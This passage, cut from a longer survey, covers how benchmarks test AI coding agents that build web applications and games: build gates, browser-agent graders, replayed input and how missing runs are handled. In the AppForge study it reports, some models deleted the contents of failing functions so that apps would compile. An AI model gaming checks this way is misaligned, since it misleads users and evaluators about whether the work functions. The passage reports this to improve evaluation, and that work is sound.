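Other papers describe OpenGame-Bench in different ways. *GameAnything* (2026) says that a VLM grades rendered visuals, which fits Luo and colleagues' reading. *GameASG-Bench* (2026) lists OpenGame-Bench among evaluations of interactive software that use some combination of play, runtime, structural and visual evidence.

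The evaluation pipeline's code would settle the question, and Jiang and colleagues promised in the April README to release it "soon". They don't seem to have done so by early December 2026. Until they do, outsiders can't inspect the script, recompute the scores or add newer models to the table.

### A benchmark from the team that tops it

OpenGame-Bench's scores also haven't been compared with human ratings. This matters most for Visual Usability, where the judge's taste may differ from a player's. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026) found such a difference in *Game-Creation-Agents*, which compared OpenGame's games with those of their own system at Tencent on 20 prompts. Their GPT-5.6 judge rated OpenGame slightly higher on art and presentation, at 0.83 against 0.80 out of 1. Ten people rated the same games without knowing which system had made each one, and they scored OpenGame clearly lower,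 at 3.03 against 3.57 out of 5. They preferred OpenGame's game in 55 of 200 choices and the other in 86, with no preference in 59. OpenGame-Bench uses a different grading procedure, so this result doesn't show that its visual scores are wrong, but it is a reason to check them against human ratings.

Jiang and colleagues designed both the benchmark and the system that ranks first on it. Several of their choices suit OpenGame, though there is no sign that they tilted the scoring on purpose. The other systems had to write Phaser code from scratch or from memory, whereas OpenGame comes with Phaser templates and documentation. Its templates fall into five families, including side-view games with gravity, top-down games and grid puzzles, and these families overlap heavily with the benchmark's genres.

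OpenGame's lead depends on the templates and fixes it collected from games it had built before. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the template library with one general skeleton, and the growing list of known bugs and fixes with a fixed checklist, OpenGame scored 60.5, 54.8 and 51.2, between 6 and 8 points below Cursor on every measure. The paper doesn't specify whether the earlier games were separate from the 150 benchmark tasks. If the two overlapped, OpenGame had already practised on some of the tasks used to score it.

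A similar doubt applies to GameCoder-27B. According to the paper, its reinforcement learning (training in which a model is rewarded for good results) used unit tests on single files, but according to the README, the rewards came from "OpenGame-Bench-style verifiers". That would mean the model was trained on checks similar to the ones used to score it. This doesn't affect the scores with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic trained.

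Independent tests support part of the result. In Huang and colleagues' study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 29.7% of the criteria when it wrote each game in one go and 55.3% when it worked inside OpenGame. Their judge agreed with people nearly as often as people agreed with each other. OpenGame therefore probably does improve on the bare model, and the gain on Huang and colleagues' prompts was larger than the 15 points of Intent Alignment that Jiang and colleagues found. With GPT-5.4, a game cost about $12 to build with OpenGame and $5 without it.

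OpenGame's lead over general-purpose coding agents has not held up as well. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VibeGame*, ran several agents in October on 30 tasks from GameCraft-Bench, which they had adapted to Phaser. Among the agents that had to make their own art, these were the overall scores:

| Agent | With GPT-6.1-Sol | With GPT-5.6-Luna |
|---|---|---|
| VibeGame | 73.0 | 50.0 |
| Codex | 68.8 | 36.8 |
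| Qwen Code | 66.7 | 38.3 |
| OpenGame | 64.9 | 33.6 |

OpenGame extends Qwen Code, and on OpenGame-Bench with Claude Sonnet 4.6 it beat Qwen Code by 7 to 13 points on each measure. On Hu and colleagues' test, it did worse than Qwen Code with both models. VibeGame, which Hu and colleagues built, also came first on its developers' own test, but they had no obvious reason to favor Codex or Qwen Code over OpenGame. With only 30 tasks, some of the smaller gaps may be chance. Newer models may also gain less from OpenGame's templates, or the templates may have suited OpenGame-Bench's 150 prompts better than they suit other games.

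## Build health: installing, starting and keeping the software running

OpenGame-Bench excludes games that don't build or load from its averages, while other benchmarks score them as zero. This choice can reverse a ranking. The fairer option depends on why the software failed, since the agent may have omitted a library or the evaluator's machine may have run out of memory.

### From an empty machine to a loaded page

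The build check usually begins in a container, an isolated copy of an operating system with a known set of programs. An agent installs software in its own workspace as it works, so a program may run there and nowhere else. In *Code That Works, Environments That Don't*, Vangala and Malik (2026) gave three coding agents 50 small programming tasks in each of four languages. They ran the results in containers that held little more than the language's basic tools. Claude Code, using Claude Opus, failed on its first attempt at 32 of the 50 C++ tasks. In 28 of those cases, the program needed a system library, such as OpenSSL or SQLite, that the container lacked. The prompt had asked for a project that would run on a clean machine, so this was the agent's mistake. But many developers' computers have these libraries, and the same programs might have run on them.

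Next, a package manager reads the project's manifest, which lists the outside packages the code needs, and downloads them and their own dependencies. This step catches names and versions that don't exist and versions that conflict with each other, but not unused packages. In Vangala and Malik's JavaScript projects, about 49% of the packages in the manifest never loaded when the program ran. Claude Code also added outside packages to 92% of the tasks that the standard library could have handled alone. Each unneeded package is more code to check for security problems.

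Some projects then need compiling, which translates the source code into a form the machine can run. A compiler catches misspelled names, missing files and parts that don't fit together. *ProjDevBench* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that left their own test code in a C++ submission. The test code had a second `main` function, where a C++ program starts, and the compiler rejected the duplicate.

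However, an app can compile even when some of its features are missing. In *AppForge*, Ran, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models to write Android apps and let them try again when an app didn't compile. In 91% of tasks, GPT-4.1 deleted the contents of the functions that caused the errors instead of repairing them, and Kimi K2 did so in 65%.

A web application must also start its server, the program that sends pages to the browser, and respond at an agreed address. *Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026) allows 180 seconds for this. The step catches missing settings, such as a database password, and services that never start. It misses servers that start normally but send an empty page, so the pipeline then opens the page in a browser.

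Two games that Kimi K2.5 built in *WebGameBench* show that the first page load can be a misleading test of whether a game works. A tile-matching game opened on a blank page, but the evaluator found a board, working rules and a score after entering the game by another route. A Breakout game loaded properly but broke after the player pressed start, because of an error in its physics code. A check of the first page alone would fail the matching game and pass Breakout, although more of the matching game seems to have worked.

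While the page is open, the pipeline records crashes, errors in the browser's console (its log of problems) and failed network requests for files or data. This catches a missing image or a broken script, but it also picks up harmless failures. For example, browsers often request a small icon for the tab, and a missing icon can appear as a failed request on a page that works perfectly. The check also misses some faults, such as the Add button on the to-do page, which does nothing when clicked but produces no message.

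The log also covers only what happens while the pipeline is monitoring the app. Ran and colleagues' pipeline includes a fuzzer, a program that feeds unexpected input to an app. During fuzzing, half of the apps that had passed the functional tests still crashed at least once.

### How often the software fails to start

Published failure rates vary widely. The oldest figures below come from *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)* (Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues, 2025), which tested Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Gemini.

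| Study | What the agents built | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Vangala and colleagues, December 2025 | 300 projects in Python, JavaScript and Java | 31.7% didn't run as delivered (Python 10.8%, Java 56.0%) |
| Lu and colleagues, February 2026 | 1,768 submissions, mostly in C++ | 4.5% didn't compile; 7.0% stopped with a runtime error |
| Tran and colleagues, March 2026 | Web applications | 14.0% didn't start for the five weakest of 16 models; none for the top models |
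| Vangala and Malik, October 2026 | 600 projects in four languages | 4% to 82% failed on the first attempt, depending on agent and language |

Much of this spread probably comes from whether the agent could try its software in the environment where the evaluator would run it. Tran and colleagues gave agents up to five hours, a terminal and a browser, and told them to build and start the application before submitting it. In Vangala and Malik's study, the agent learned what was wrong in the container only after its first attempt, when the researchers passed the error messages back, up to ten times per project. By the end, 94% to 100% of projects ran for every agent in every language, and most repairs took three rounds or fewer. A developer could therefore fix most of these failures with little effort by pasting the error into the conversation, but somebody who can't program might not manage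 to do this.

No agent was reliable in every language on the first attempt. Claude Code succeeded on 96% of JavaScript tasks but only 18% of Java tasks. Gemini Code Assist did worst in Python, at 32%, and was the best of the three in C++, at 80%. A single-language benchmark could therefore rank the agents very differently depending on the language chosen.

Starting successfully is a poor predictor of how well an application will work. For the five weakest models on Vibe Code Bench, 73.2% of applications scored zero. Only 14.0% had failed to start, so about 59% started and then failed every user task the evaluator attempted, such as signing up and publishing a post. None of the top five models' applications failed to start, yet 12.8% scored zero. The start check therefore helped identify weak models but couldn't distinguish between the strong ones.

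In other benchmarks too, passing the build check is weak evidence that the software is usable. In June 2026, most of the strong agents that Luo and colleagues tested produced games that launched, but the best of them, Claude Opus 4.7, scored only 41.5%. Of the 1,284 failed submissions in ProjDevBench, 740 gave wrong answers and only 80 had compile errors.

### Gates and graded scores

Some benchmarks treat the build as a gate, so that software which fails it scores zero on everything. Luo and colleagues write this as a multiplication:

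Score = BUILD × (weighted average of the four category scores)

BUILD is 1 if the game launches and 0 if it doesn't. Vibe Code Bench in effect has the same rule, because an application that doesn't start fails all of its user tasks. The argument for this rule is that nobody can use an application that won't open, however good its code is. The drawback is that an application that fails to start because of one wrong line in a configuration file gets the same score as an empty folder.

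The criteria for passing a build gate can matter as much as having one. In Luo and colleagues' benchmark, BUILD is also 0 if the grader can't read any of the agent's recorded inputs. All five of MiMo-V2.5-Pro's zero scores were for games that built correctly but had no recordings. DeepSeek-V4-Pro often didn't meet the recording requirement and scored 2.2%, against 39.5% for GPT-5.5. On WebGameBench, which doesn't require recordings, 62.2% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's games were usable, close to GPT-5.5's 63.6%. The two benchmarks also differ in game engine, harness and scoring, so the recording requirement doesn't explain the whole difference. But the 2.2% alone could easily lead a reader to conclude that the model can't make games.

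Other benchmarks give partial credit instead, OpenGame-Bench through its graded Build Health score and ProjDevBench through weighted test cases. ProjDevBench's 20 projects, including a bookstore system and a BASIC interpreter, come from a platform for university programming courses. A judging program compiles and runs each submission, then awards points for the test cases the submission passes. These points make up 80% of the final score. The other 20% comes from a language model that reviews the code. The model's verdicts on rule violations matched those of human reviewers 85% of the time (kappa 0.71).

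The best combination in February 2026, Codex with GPT-5, scored 77.9. Across all agents, only 27% of submissions passed everything, so an all-or-nothing score would have hidden a lot of partly working software. The review also found build faults that the tests missed, such as programs with the wrong file name and work that an agent had saved locally but never uploaded. A project that doesn't compile passes no tests, but the formula could apparently still give it up to 20 points for its code.

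Gates favor reliable agents over agents that produce excellent software some of the time. Graded scores reduce this advantage by an amount that depends on the weights. Once nearly every agent's software starts, a gate stops affecting the ranking, and a graded score mostly reflects smaller faults such as missing files. Evaluations could publish the start rate separately, alongside the score with failures counted as zero.

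### Telling the agent's failures from the evaluator's

WebGameBench counts a game as unusable if it can't be installed, built, served or opened because of something in the game itself. It excludes a run if the evaluator or its infrastructure failed, if the recorded evidence is corrupt, or if the evaluator ran out of time and nobody could resolve the case. This is a sensible rule, but the same error message can have either cause:

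| Symptom | Agent's failure | Evaluator's failure |
|---|---|---|
| A package doesn't download | The manifest names a package that doesn't exist | The evaluator's package mirror (a local copy of the public package store) is down or incomplete |
| The port, or numbered connection point, is already in use | The application starts two servers on one port | A server from an earlier run is still going |
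| The time limit runs out | The program is stuck in an endless loop | The machine is overloaded or the limit is too short |
| The system stops the program for using too much memory | The program never releases memory | The limit leaves no room for a brief peak |

In many cases, two simple tests can show whether the application or the evaluation setup caused a failure. The evaluator can run an application that is known to work through the same pipeline, and if that fails too, the pipeline is at fault. The evaluator can also rerun the failed artifact in a fresh container with more time and memory. *Behind the Scenes of Vibe Code Bench* (Krishnan, 2025) describes a similar check that Vals AI, which runs the benchmark, made before launch. The company used a minimal application that needed every service in the environment, and revised the instructions until all the frontier models could build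 it.

It is still sometimes debatable whether the agent is at fault. One of Kimi K2.5's games on WebGameBench didn't install because its lockfile, which records the exact version and source of each package, pointed to a private package store. WebGameBench counts this as the agent's failure, since no outside user could have installed the game. But package managers often copy the store's address from the settings of the machine they run on, so it may have come from the agent's workspace rather than from the agent.

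Time limits raise a similar problem. Krishnan found that some models were still adding features when their five hours ran out, so they had nothing ready to deploy and scored zero. They had received no warning, so Vals AI began giving one when 30 minutes remained. GPT-5 sometimes used up its time by running a command that never finishes, which is more clearly a failure of the model. Vibe Code Bench also marks a user task as failed if the evaluator's browser agent returns no result, for example because it timed out. This counts some of the evaluator's failures against the coding agent, whereas WebGameBench would exclude them.

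Anthropic traced another such problem to memory limits in *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026). Its system stopped a container as soon as it exceeded its memory limit, so a brief peak could end a run that would otherwise have succeeded. An unofficial summary, *infrastructure noise*, reports infrastructure error rates of 5.8% under these strict limits, 2.1% with three times the resources and 0.5% with no limits. Tripling the resources made no clear difference to success rates, because most of the runs that crashed under the strict limits would have failed anyway. If that is common, runs lost to infrastructure errors are harder or worse than average, and excluding them makes an agent look slightly better than it is.

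### Averages with missing runs

Suppose system A's software runs on all 100 tasks of a benchmark and scores 60 on average. System B's software runs on only 70 of the tasks and averages 70 on those. B is ahead if the average includes only valid runs. If the 30 failures count as zero, B's average drops to 0.7 × 70 = 49, well below A's 60.

The order therefore depends on how many of the 30 failures the evaluator caused. If only those runs are excluded and there are at least 19 of them, B's average rises above 60 and B leads again. With fewer, A stays ahead.

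B may also lead on valid runs because its average leaves out the harder tasks. A might score 72 on the 70 tasks where B's software ran and 32 on the other 30, for an average of 60. A would then be better than B even on those 70 tasks, and would trail only because its average includes the harder ones. Comparing the two systems only on tasks where both have a score would show this.

When nobody knows how the missing runs would have turned out, it is still possible to work out the range in which the full result must lie. Suppose that n is the number of tasks, v the number with valid labels and u the number labeled usable. The lowest possible rate assumes that every missing game is unusable, and the highest assumes that every one is usable:

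u / n ≤ usable rate ≤ (u + n − v) / n

WebGameBench has 111 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 has 100 valid labels, of which 73 are usable, and the published rate is 73.0%. With all 11 missing labels counted as unusable, the rate is 73/111, or 65.8%. With all of them counted as usable, it is 84/111, or 75.7%. The same calculation for two other models gives:

| Model | Usable / valid | Published rate | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
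|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80 / 104 | 76.9% | 72.1% | 78.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73 / 100 | 73.0% | 65.8% | 75.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 70 / 110 | 63.6% | 63.1% | 64.0% |

Both Claude models stay ahead of GPT-5.5 whatever the missing labels would have been. The order of the two Claude models is uncertain because their ranges overlap. The ranges account only for missing labels, not for wrong labels or variation between attempts by the same agent.

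The missing labels don't look random, either. Across WebGameBench's 14 configurations, 55 labels are missing, and 27 of them are for the three Claude models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's two configurations have none missing. The evaluator may have had a temporary fault when it ran the Claude games. Or those games may have had something in common, such as length, that made the evaluator run out of time, in which case excluding them removes a particular kind of game from the results.

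### Repeating the check

The build check is the most repeatable part of the pipeline because it consists mostly of fixed commands. The same files in the same container should give the same result each time, provided there is enough time and memory. Later stages add a model that clicks or judges, but their results can also be fairly stable. Tran and colleagues evaluated 18 finished applications five times each, and the standard errors of the average scores were between 1 and 3 percentage points. These errors include variation from the browser agent, so the start check alone presumably varies less.

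Asking the agent to build the software again changes the score much more. In the same experiment, differences between an agent's attempts accounted for 74% to 93% of the variation in scores, depending on the model. Scores from ordinary test suites also vary between attempts. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that a pass rate based on one run per task could shift by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run.

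Vangala and Malik had Claude Code do every task three times and compared the manifests. It never listed the same packages all three times for any task in any language. On average, two lists for the same task had only 7% to 14% of their combined packages in common. A successful install of one version is therefore weak evidence that the next will install.

Unchanged files can stop working when the packages they download change. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents, and found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks, some of them caused by this kind of drift. Repairing the tasks raised agents' scores by up to 12 points but hardly changed the agents' ranking (rank correlation 0.958). According to the Terminal-Bench release notes (2026), the largest gains came on tasks that had failed because of drift, unsuitable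 resource limits or errors in the specification.

Terminal-Bench now uses version numbers to show which results are still comparable. Under the rules published with version 4.0, a change to the agent's environment, including its memory or time limit, requires rerunning every agent, while a change to the grader requires only regrading the existing work.

An evaluator can avoid most drift by saving the finished container with all its packages, so that others can start the same software later. But a user who receives the project has to install those packages from the internet. To test that installation, the evaluator must build the software from scratch, as Vibe Code Bench does, even though the result may change over time.

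## Operating the program: scripts, browser agents and replayed input

Once the software is running, something has to use it. The evaluator can't know beforehand where an agent put its buttons or which key makes a character jump. Evaluations deal with this in four ways:

- The request fixes some details of the interface, and a script relies on them.
- A browser agent follows written test steps and finds the controls itself.
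- A browser agent explores the program with only the specification to guide it.
- The coding agent supplies a recording of how to operate its own program.

### Scripts and the details they depend on

A scripted browser test is a short program that carries out fixed actions and checks for fixed results. Many people write such tests with Playwright, a Microsoft library for controlling browsers. A Playwright test for the to-do page could contain these lines:

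```js
await page.getByLabel("New task").fill("Buy milk");
await page.getByRole("button", { name: "Add" }).click();
await expect(page.getByRole("listitem")).toHaveText(["Buy milk"]);
```

The script types "Buy milk" into the box labelled "New task", clicks the "Add" button and checks that the list holds one item with that text. It finishes within seconds, costs almost nothing and would catch the dead button. But it would also fail some working pages. The user asked for a button called "Add" but never specified a label for the text box, so a page that labelled the box differently would fail. A page with a "Delete" button beside each task would also fail, because the list item's text would then include the word "Delete" and no longer match.

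*The Agents on Rails Files* (Dementyev and Turner, 2026) describes how this problem arose in a benchmark for models that write Ruby on Rails web applications. In the first two stages, the instructions fix enough of the code's structure for ordinary Rails tests to work. In the third stage, released in October 2026, many tasks ask for an application built from scratch to product-level instructions. Tests for these tasks can only work from outside, through a browser or, where the instructions define one, through an interface for other programs. Dementyev and Turner want the tasks to resemble real requests, which rarely name every button and field.

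An interface contract is the set of details that a request fixes so that a script can rely on them. Test authors can choose between several kinds:

- Visible labels: the request gives the wording of the important buttons and fields. This is close to how people write, but few would do it for a whole application.
- Hidden markers: the request asks for fixed identifiers in the page's code, such as `data-testid="add-task"`. The agent can then choose any wording and layout. But no ordinary user would ask for such markers, and a page that works fails if the agent forgets one.
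- Addresses and data formats: the request defines how other programs send data to the application and read it back. A script can check this quickly and exactly, but it bypasses the screen and wouldn't notice a dead button.
- Positions: the request includes a picture of the design, and the script looks for each control near the place where the picture shows it.

Testing a program from outside has the advantage of not depending on its programming language. Dementyev and Turner ran the same checks on applications written in Rust.

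*VISTA* (Guo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses the positions of controls as the contract. The researchers started from designs for ten applications, including a job board, a music service and a chat program, made in Figma, a program for drawing interfaces. People marked 3,253 controls on the designs' 128 pages and noted what each should do, such as open another page or accept text. The researchers first tried having an agent mark the controls, but it often disagreed with people about small buttons and text links.

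To grade an application, a program opens each page, lines it up with the design and looks for a working control near each marked position. It then runs a Playwright check suited to that kind of control. Each control i gets a location score L and a behavior score B, both between 0 and 1, and the application's score is the average of their products over its N controls:

S = (1/N) × Σ Lᵢ × Bᵢ

A search box that works perfectly but gets half credit for its position contributes 0.5. Something that looks like a button but isn't a real control contributes nothing.

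The best of the four agents, Claude Opus in Claude Code, scored only 0.261. GPT-5.5 had the highest location score, 0.602, and the lowest behavior score, 0.283, so its pages resembled the designs, but their controls often didn't work as expected.

In one condition, the agents received only a text description, but the grader still compared their pages with a design they had never seen. When they could choose their own framework, their location score was 0.489 with text alone and 0.600 with screenshots and the structure of the Figma file. Some of this gap must come from sensible layouts that differed from the designer's. The overall score rose only from 0.242 to 0.261, so these differences in layout are probably not the main reason the scores are so low.

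A model can write the script after reading the finished code, which avoids the need for a contract. Krishnan reports that Vals AI tried this for Vibe Code Bench, with both unit tests and Playwright. The company had found that fixing an application's structure in advance made it easier to test but made the request less like a real user's. It eventually dropped both kinds of generated test and relied on a browser agent alone. Tests written from the code can also miss the code's faults. A model that reads the to-do page's code might call `onAdd` directly and never discover that the button doesn't call it.

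### Browser agents that follow written tests

A browser agent can follow a written test such as "Add a task called 'Buy milk' and check that it appears in the list." The agent looks at the page, decides what to click, and reports whether the expected result appeared. The same test works whether the software shows tasks in a list, a table or a row of cards.

*You Don't Know Until You Click* (Bian, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents AppEvalPilot, an agent that writes its own tests. The paper's benchmark has 194 tasks, half for software that mainly displays information and the rest for data tools, analysis tools and games. Each task has a short description, a list of features and sometimes material to use, such as photographs or a dataset. A model turns the features into roughly 15 to 20 test cases. The agent then operates the application with simulated mouse and keyboard input, working from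 screenshots and the accessibility tree, a text description of the interface that screen readers also use.

The agent marks each test as passed, failed or uncertain. Uncertain results count as zero, so the application loses credit when the agent can't reach a conclusion. Testing one application took nine minutes and cost $0.26 in 2025.

On 54 of the tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.31 out of 1, Kimi K2 0.39 and Qwen3-Coder 0.53, all without an agent harness. Two commercial application builders, Lovable and MGX, scored 0.74 and 0.60. These results are from 2025, and newer models have replaced the ones tested.

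If a model writes the tests, any feature it leaves out of them goes unchecked. But good test cases do seem to help the agent that runs them. The other browser agents that Bian and colleagues tried all agreed more closely with human testers when they followed ready-made test cases than when they had to plan their own from the feature list.

People review the tests for Vibe Code Bench. The benchmark launched in November 2025 with 100 specifications, containing about 1,000 workflows and 10,000 steps, according to Krishnan. An agent called Browser Use carries out the steps and saves screenshots and page contents as it goes. For example, one specification describes Zeeter, a social network where people publish short messages, and a workflow for it might have the agent sign up, publish a message, and check that a follower can see it.

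Even this approach needs a few details specified in advance. Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* (2026) lists the changes the company made in February 2026 after the first version. The company clarified the instructions for how signing in should work and specified the email address for each test so that two tests wouldn't try to register the same one. It also gave the browser agent sample files to upload and better ways to use date pickers and wait for slow actions.

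In the first versions, an application passed a workflow if 90% of its steps succeeded. Since 23 November 2026, every step has to succeed. The old rule could pass an application that failed at the workflow's main purpose. In a ten-step workflow for Zeeter, for example, the one failed step might be the follower seeing the message.

The browser agent's own mistakes matter more under the new rule. If the agent wrongly fails 1% of working steps, independently of each other, a ten-step workflow that works perfectly passes about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰). Under the old rule, the same workflow would have passed more than 99% of the time, because one wrong failure didn't change the result.

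Vals AI therefore added a second model that reviews every failed check against the saved evidence and upholds the failure only if the evidence supports it. As described, this model reviews only failures, so it can correct false negatives but not false positives. The company also removed test steps that were ambiguous or impossible to complete. It then regraded the applications that models had already built, so that any change in a score came from the grading alone. All scores fell, so the stricter rule lowered them more than the overturned failures raised them.

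This is a selection from the leaderboard of 3 December 2026, with the listed cost of building one application:

| Model | Score | Cost to build |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 83.5% | $22.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 80.9% | $19.73 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 80.2% | $6.76 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 79.5% | $3.23 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 74.6% | $0.58 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 3.0% | $0.54 |

An application's score is the percentage of its workflows that pass, and a model's score is the average over all applications. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 4 Neon and GPT-6.2 Sol scored within 1.4 points of each other. When Tran and colleagues regraded the same applications several times with an earlier version of the evaluator, the standard errors were between 1 and 3 points, so the order of these three could easily change.

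Grading an application now costs about $2, down from $10 to $20 in November 2025, when grading often cost more than building the application. That is still over three times what it costs to build one with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017.

*WebUIProof* has more tests per page but leaves the builder less freedom. Its 219 tasks include 149 ordinary interfaces, such as dashboards and games, and 70 interactive 3D scenes, such as colliding objects. The request lists the elements that the page must contain, with identifiers and hints about where to find them. About 3,000 tests cover 97% of these elements. Each test gives the starting conditions, the steps and the expected results, and a page can earn half credit if it produces only some of those results.

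The browser agent may take up to 15 steps per task. When the researchers tried a limit of five on a sample, the agent ran out of steps in about 7% of cases, but it never did with 15. A low limit saves money, but it can make a page with a long menu look worse than one with everything on the first screen.

Claude Sonnet 4 did best of the eight commercial models, all from 2025 or earlier, with 46.1% on ordinary interfaces and 40.2% on 3D scenes. It lost points for different reasons on each. About 30% of its ordinary interfaces didn't build, while its 3D scenes all built but failed half of the tests completely.

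### Applications that grow over several requests

People who build software with an agent usually ask for more features later. *EvoWeb* tests how agents handle this, with ten successive requests for each of 32 applications, 320 in all. The first request describes the application, and the others add features modelled on those of real websites. The coding agent keeps its code and the conversation from one request to the next, but it never sees its test results.

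After each follow-up request, a browser agent runs five tests. Three check the new feature, one checks that it works with an earlier feature, and one repeats a test from an earlier request. If the repeated test fails, the coding agent may have broken the earlier feature, or the feature may never have worked.

The requests include any data that the tests need. For example, a request for a feature that sorts tasks would list some tasks that the page should already contain. The browser agent then doesn't have to create them, and a fault in the form for adding tasks can't interfere with the sorting test. This adds a requirement for the page's content but not for its design.

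A plain average over ten requests would assume that the user carries on however bad the results are. EvoWeb instead models a user with a tolerance t between 0 and 1, who gives up after the first request that scores below t. All later requests count as zero. Q(t) is the average score over all the requests under this rule. Since nobody knows how patient users are, the final Grade averages over every possible tolerance:

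Grade = ∫₀¹ Q(t) dt

If an application has three requests that score 1.0, 0.6 and 0.8, a user with a tolerance of 0.6 or less sees all three, so Q is 2.4/3, or 0.8. A more demanding user leaves after the second request, so Q is 1.6/3, or about 0.53. The Grade is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.53, or about 0.69. An early failure lowers the Grade more than a late one. If the weak result had come last, only users with a tolerance above 0.8 would have left early, and the Grade would have been 0.76.

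In October 2026, Claude Fable 5 had a Grade of 0.694 and Kimi K3 had 0.684, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-5.6 Sol followed with 0.622, and the weakest of the 14 models, Qwen3.5 35B-A3B, had 0.162. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2, which both did better than Fable 5 on Vibe Code Bench.

Across eight models, the average Grade was lowest, at 0.51, on tests that combined a new feature with an old one. It was 0.55 on tests of new features and 0.58 on repeated tests. Claude Haiku 4.5 often gave each page its own copy of the data, so a record that the user added on one page never appeared on pages built later. An evaluation that tested each feature separately could easily miss this fault, because each page might look fine on its own.

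### Free exploration against a specification

Written test steps are harder to prepare for games, because two good versions of the same game can play differently. The evaluator in *WebGameBench* receives only the game's address and the specification the coding agent worked from. The specification covers the controls, the rules, what the player should see, and how the game ends and restarts. The benchmark's 111 specifications average 36 separately observable requirements each, and the longest has 80.

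The evaluator is OpenAI's Codex agent, running a GPT-5.4 model and controlling the Chrome browser. It has up to two hours per game and no limit on actions. It first tries the game briefly, then writes its own list of checks from the specification. For each check, it records the game's state beforehand, the action and the visible result. It may read the game's code to explain a failure, but it can't accept the code as proof that something works. It then marks each requirement as passed, failed or unverified and labels the game excellent, usable or unusable.

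Some game rules apply only in situations that rarely come up. To test what happens when a player clears four lines at once in a game like Tetris, the evaluator would first have to play well enough to set up that move. It may change the game's internal state instead, but it must then confirm that the change took effect and perform the last action with ordinary keyboard or mouse input. If it can't set up the situation, the requirement doesn't count as failed.

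In one such game, the evaluator raised the score to just below the target for the next level, played on, and found that the level never changed. In a game like UNO, it gave itself particular cards and found that the game accepted illegal moves and didn't end immediately when a player's hand was empty. A person might need many rounds to notice these faults. But a state that the evaluator creates by hand may be one that ordinary play can never reach, so a feature can pass even though no player will ever see it.

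In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest share of usable games, 76.9%, but only 20.2% of its games were rated excellent. The evaluator may have been too strict with the "excellent" label, since human reviewers gave it to several games that the evaluator had rated only usable. Across all models, 74% of games were usable at the easiest of four difficulty levels, 76% at the second, 52% at the third and 13% at the hardest. The figure for the hardest level is rough because that level contains only seven specifications.

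The evaluator plans its own checks, so two games built from the same specification may undergo different tests. For three of the models, the sessions averaged 31 to 35 turns, and the longest had 75. Even though a turn may contain several actions, sessions of this length leave little room to examine 36 requirements thoroughly. Each game also had only one session in the main results, so it isn't clear how often a second session would produce a different label. Luo and colleagues object to free exploration because, in their view, it makes the score depend partly on how the evaluator chooses to explore.

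### Replaying the builder's own input

In GameCraft-Bench, the coding agent that builds the game also shows how to play it. The benchmark has 140 tasks for Godot, an open-source program for making games. With each game, the agent submits between one and ten recordings, which are text files listing key presses and mouse actions with their times. A short one might look like this:

```json
{
  "scenario": "second_level",
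  "duration_frames": 300,
  "events": [
    {"frame": 30, "type": "key_press", "keycode": "D"},
    {"frame": 120, "type": "mouse_click", "button": "left", "x": 640, "y": 360}
  ]
}
```

The grader plays 30 frames per second, so it presses D after one second, clicks the middle of the window after four, and stops after ten. The optional `scenario` line starts the game in a prepared situation, here the second level.

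For every recording, the grader starts a fresh copy of the game, replays the input and films the screen. It takes two still images per second from at most 20 seconds of play, and a GPT-5.5 judge compares them with a rubric that the coding agent hasn't seen. A requirement that only has to be met once, such as including a second type of soldier, gets its highest score across the recordings, while one that should always hold, such as readable text, gets its average score.

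The rubric has four categories: Mechanics (whether the game responds and follows its rules), Depth (how much there is to do), Visuals (whether the player can read the situation on the screen) and Art (whether it looks like a finished game). The formula is:

Score = Build × (0.15 Mechanics + 0.35 Depth + 0.15 Visuals + 0.35 Art)

Claude Opus 4.7 had the best result in June 2026. Its category scores were 55.34, 39.48, 42.78 and 36.86, which give:

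0.15 × 55.34 + 0.35 × 39.48 + 0.15 × 42.78 + 0.35 × 36.86 = 8.30 + 13.82 + 6.42 + 12.90 = 41.44

The published score is 41.46%. The difference is too large to come from rounding, but Luo and colleagues describe the weights as defaults, so a few tasks may use different ones.

The weights favor rich, good-looking games. A game with perfect mechanics but no other points would score 15. Luo and colleagues chose these weights because they think a complete game should be more than a working prototype. The weighting makes little difference to Opus 4.7's score, which would be 43.6 with equal weights.

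Agents that play through the screen can mistime jumps. Replaying recorded input avoids this because each key press can be timed to the exact frame. Replay also lets the grader see a late stage of the game within seconds.

The drawback is that a game without a usable recording scores zero, which largely explains DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score of 2.15%. The model scored zero on all 35 tasks in four of the 15 game families. Its four category scores were all between 1.7 and 2.6, but they aren't reliable measures of the games' mechanics or art, because the judge often had no gameplay to look at.

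The instructions asked for recordings, so omitting them is a failure to follow instructions, but it would hardly matter to somebody who wanted a game. Luo and colleagues report separately how many submissions had a valid recording, which at least shows where the score came from. Averaging only the games with valid recordings would also help, although it would raise the same problems with missing runs as build failures do.

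Even with valid recordings, the judge sees only what the builder chose to show. An agent can build a good game and demonstrate it badly, or leave out the parts that don't work. A prepared scenario can also hide a fault. If a blocked exit in the first level keeps players from reaching the second, a recording that starts in the second level will still look fine.

The June scores are now old. In October, Hu, Li and colleagues ran agents with GPT-6.1-Sol that scored much higher, but they used only 30 of the tasks and a different game engine.

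### Cost, repeatability, coverage and freedom

| Method | Cost of grading | Repeatability | Coverage | Freedom for the builder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Almost nothing per run, but people must write the tests or mark the controls | Same actions every time | Only what the script's author foresaw | Low: the interface must match the contract |
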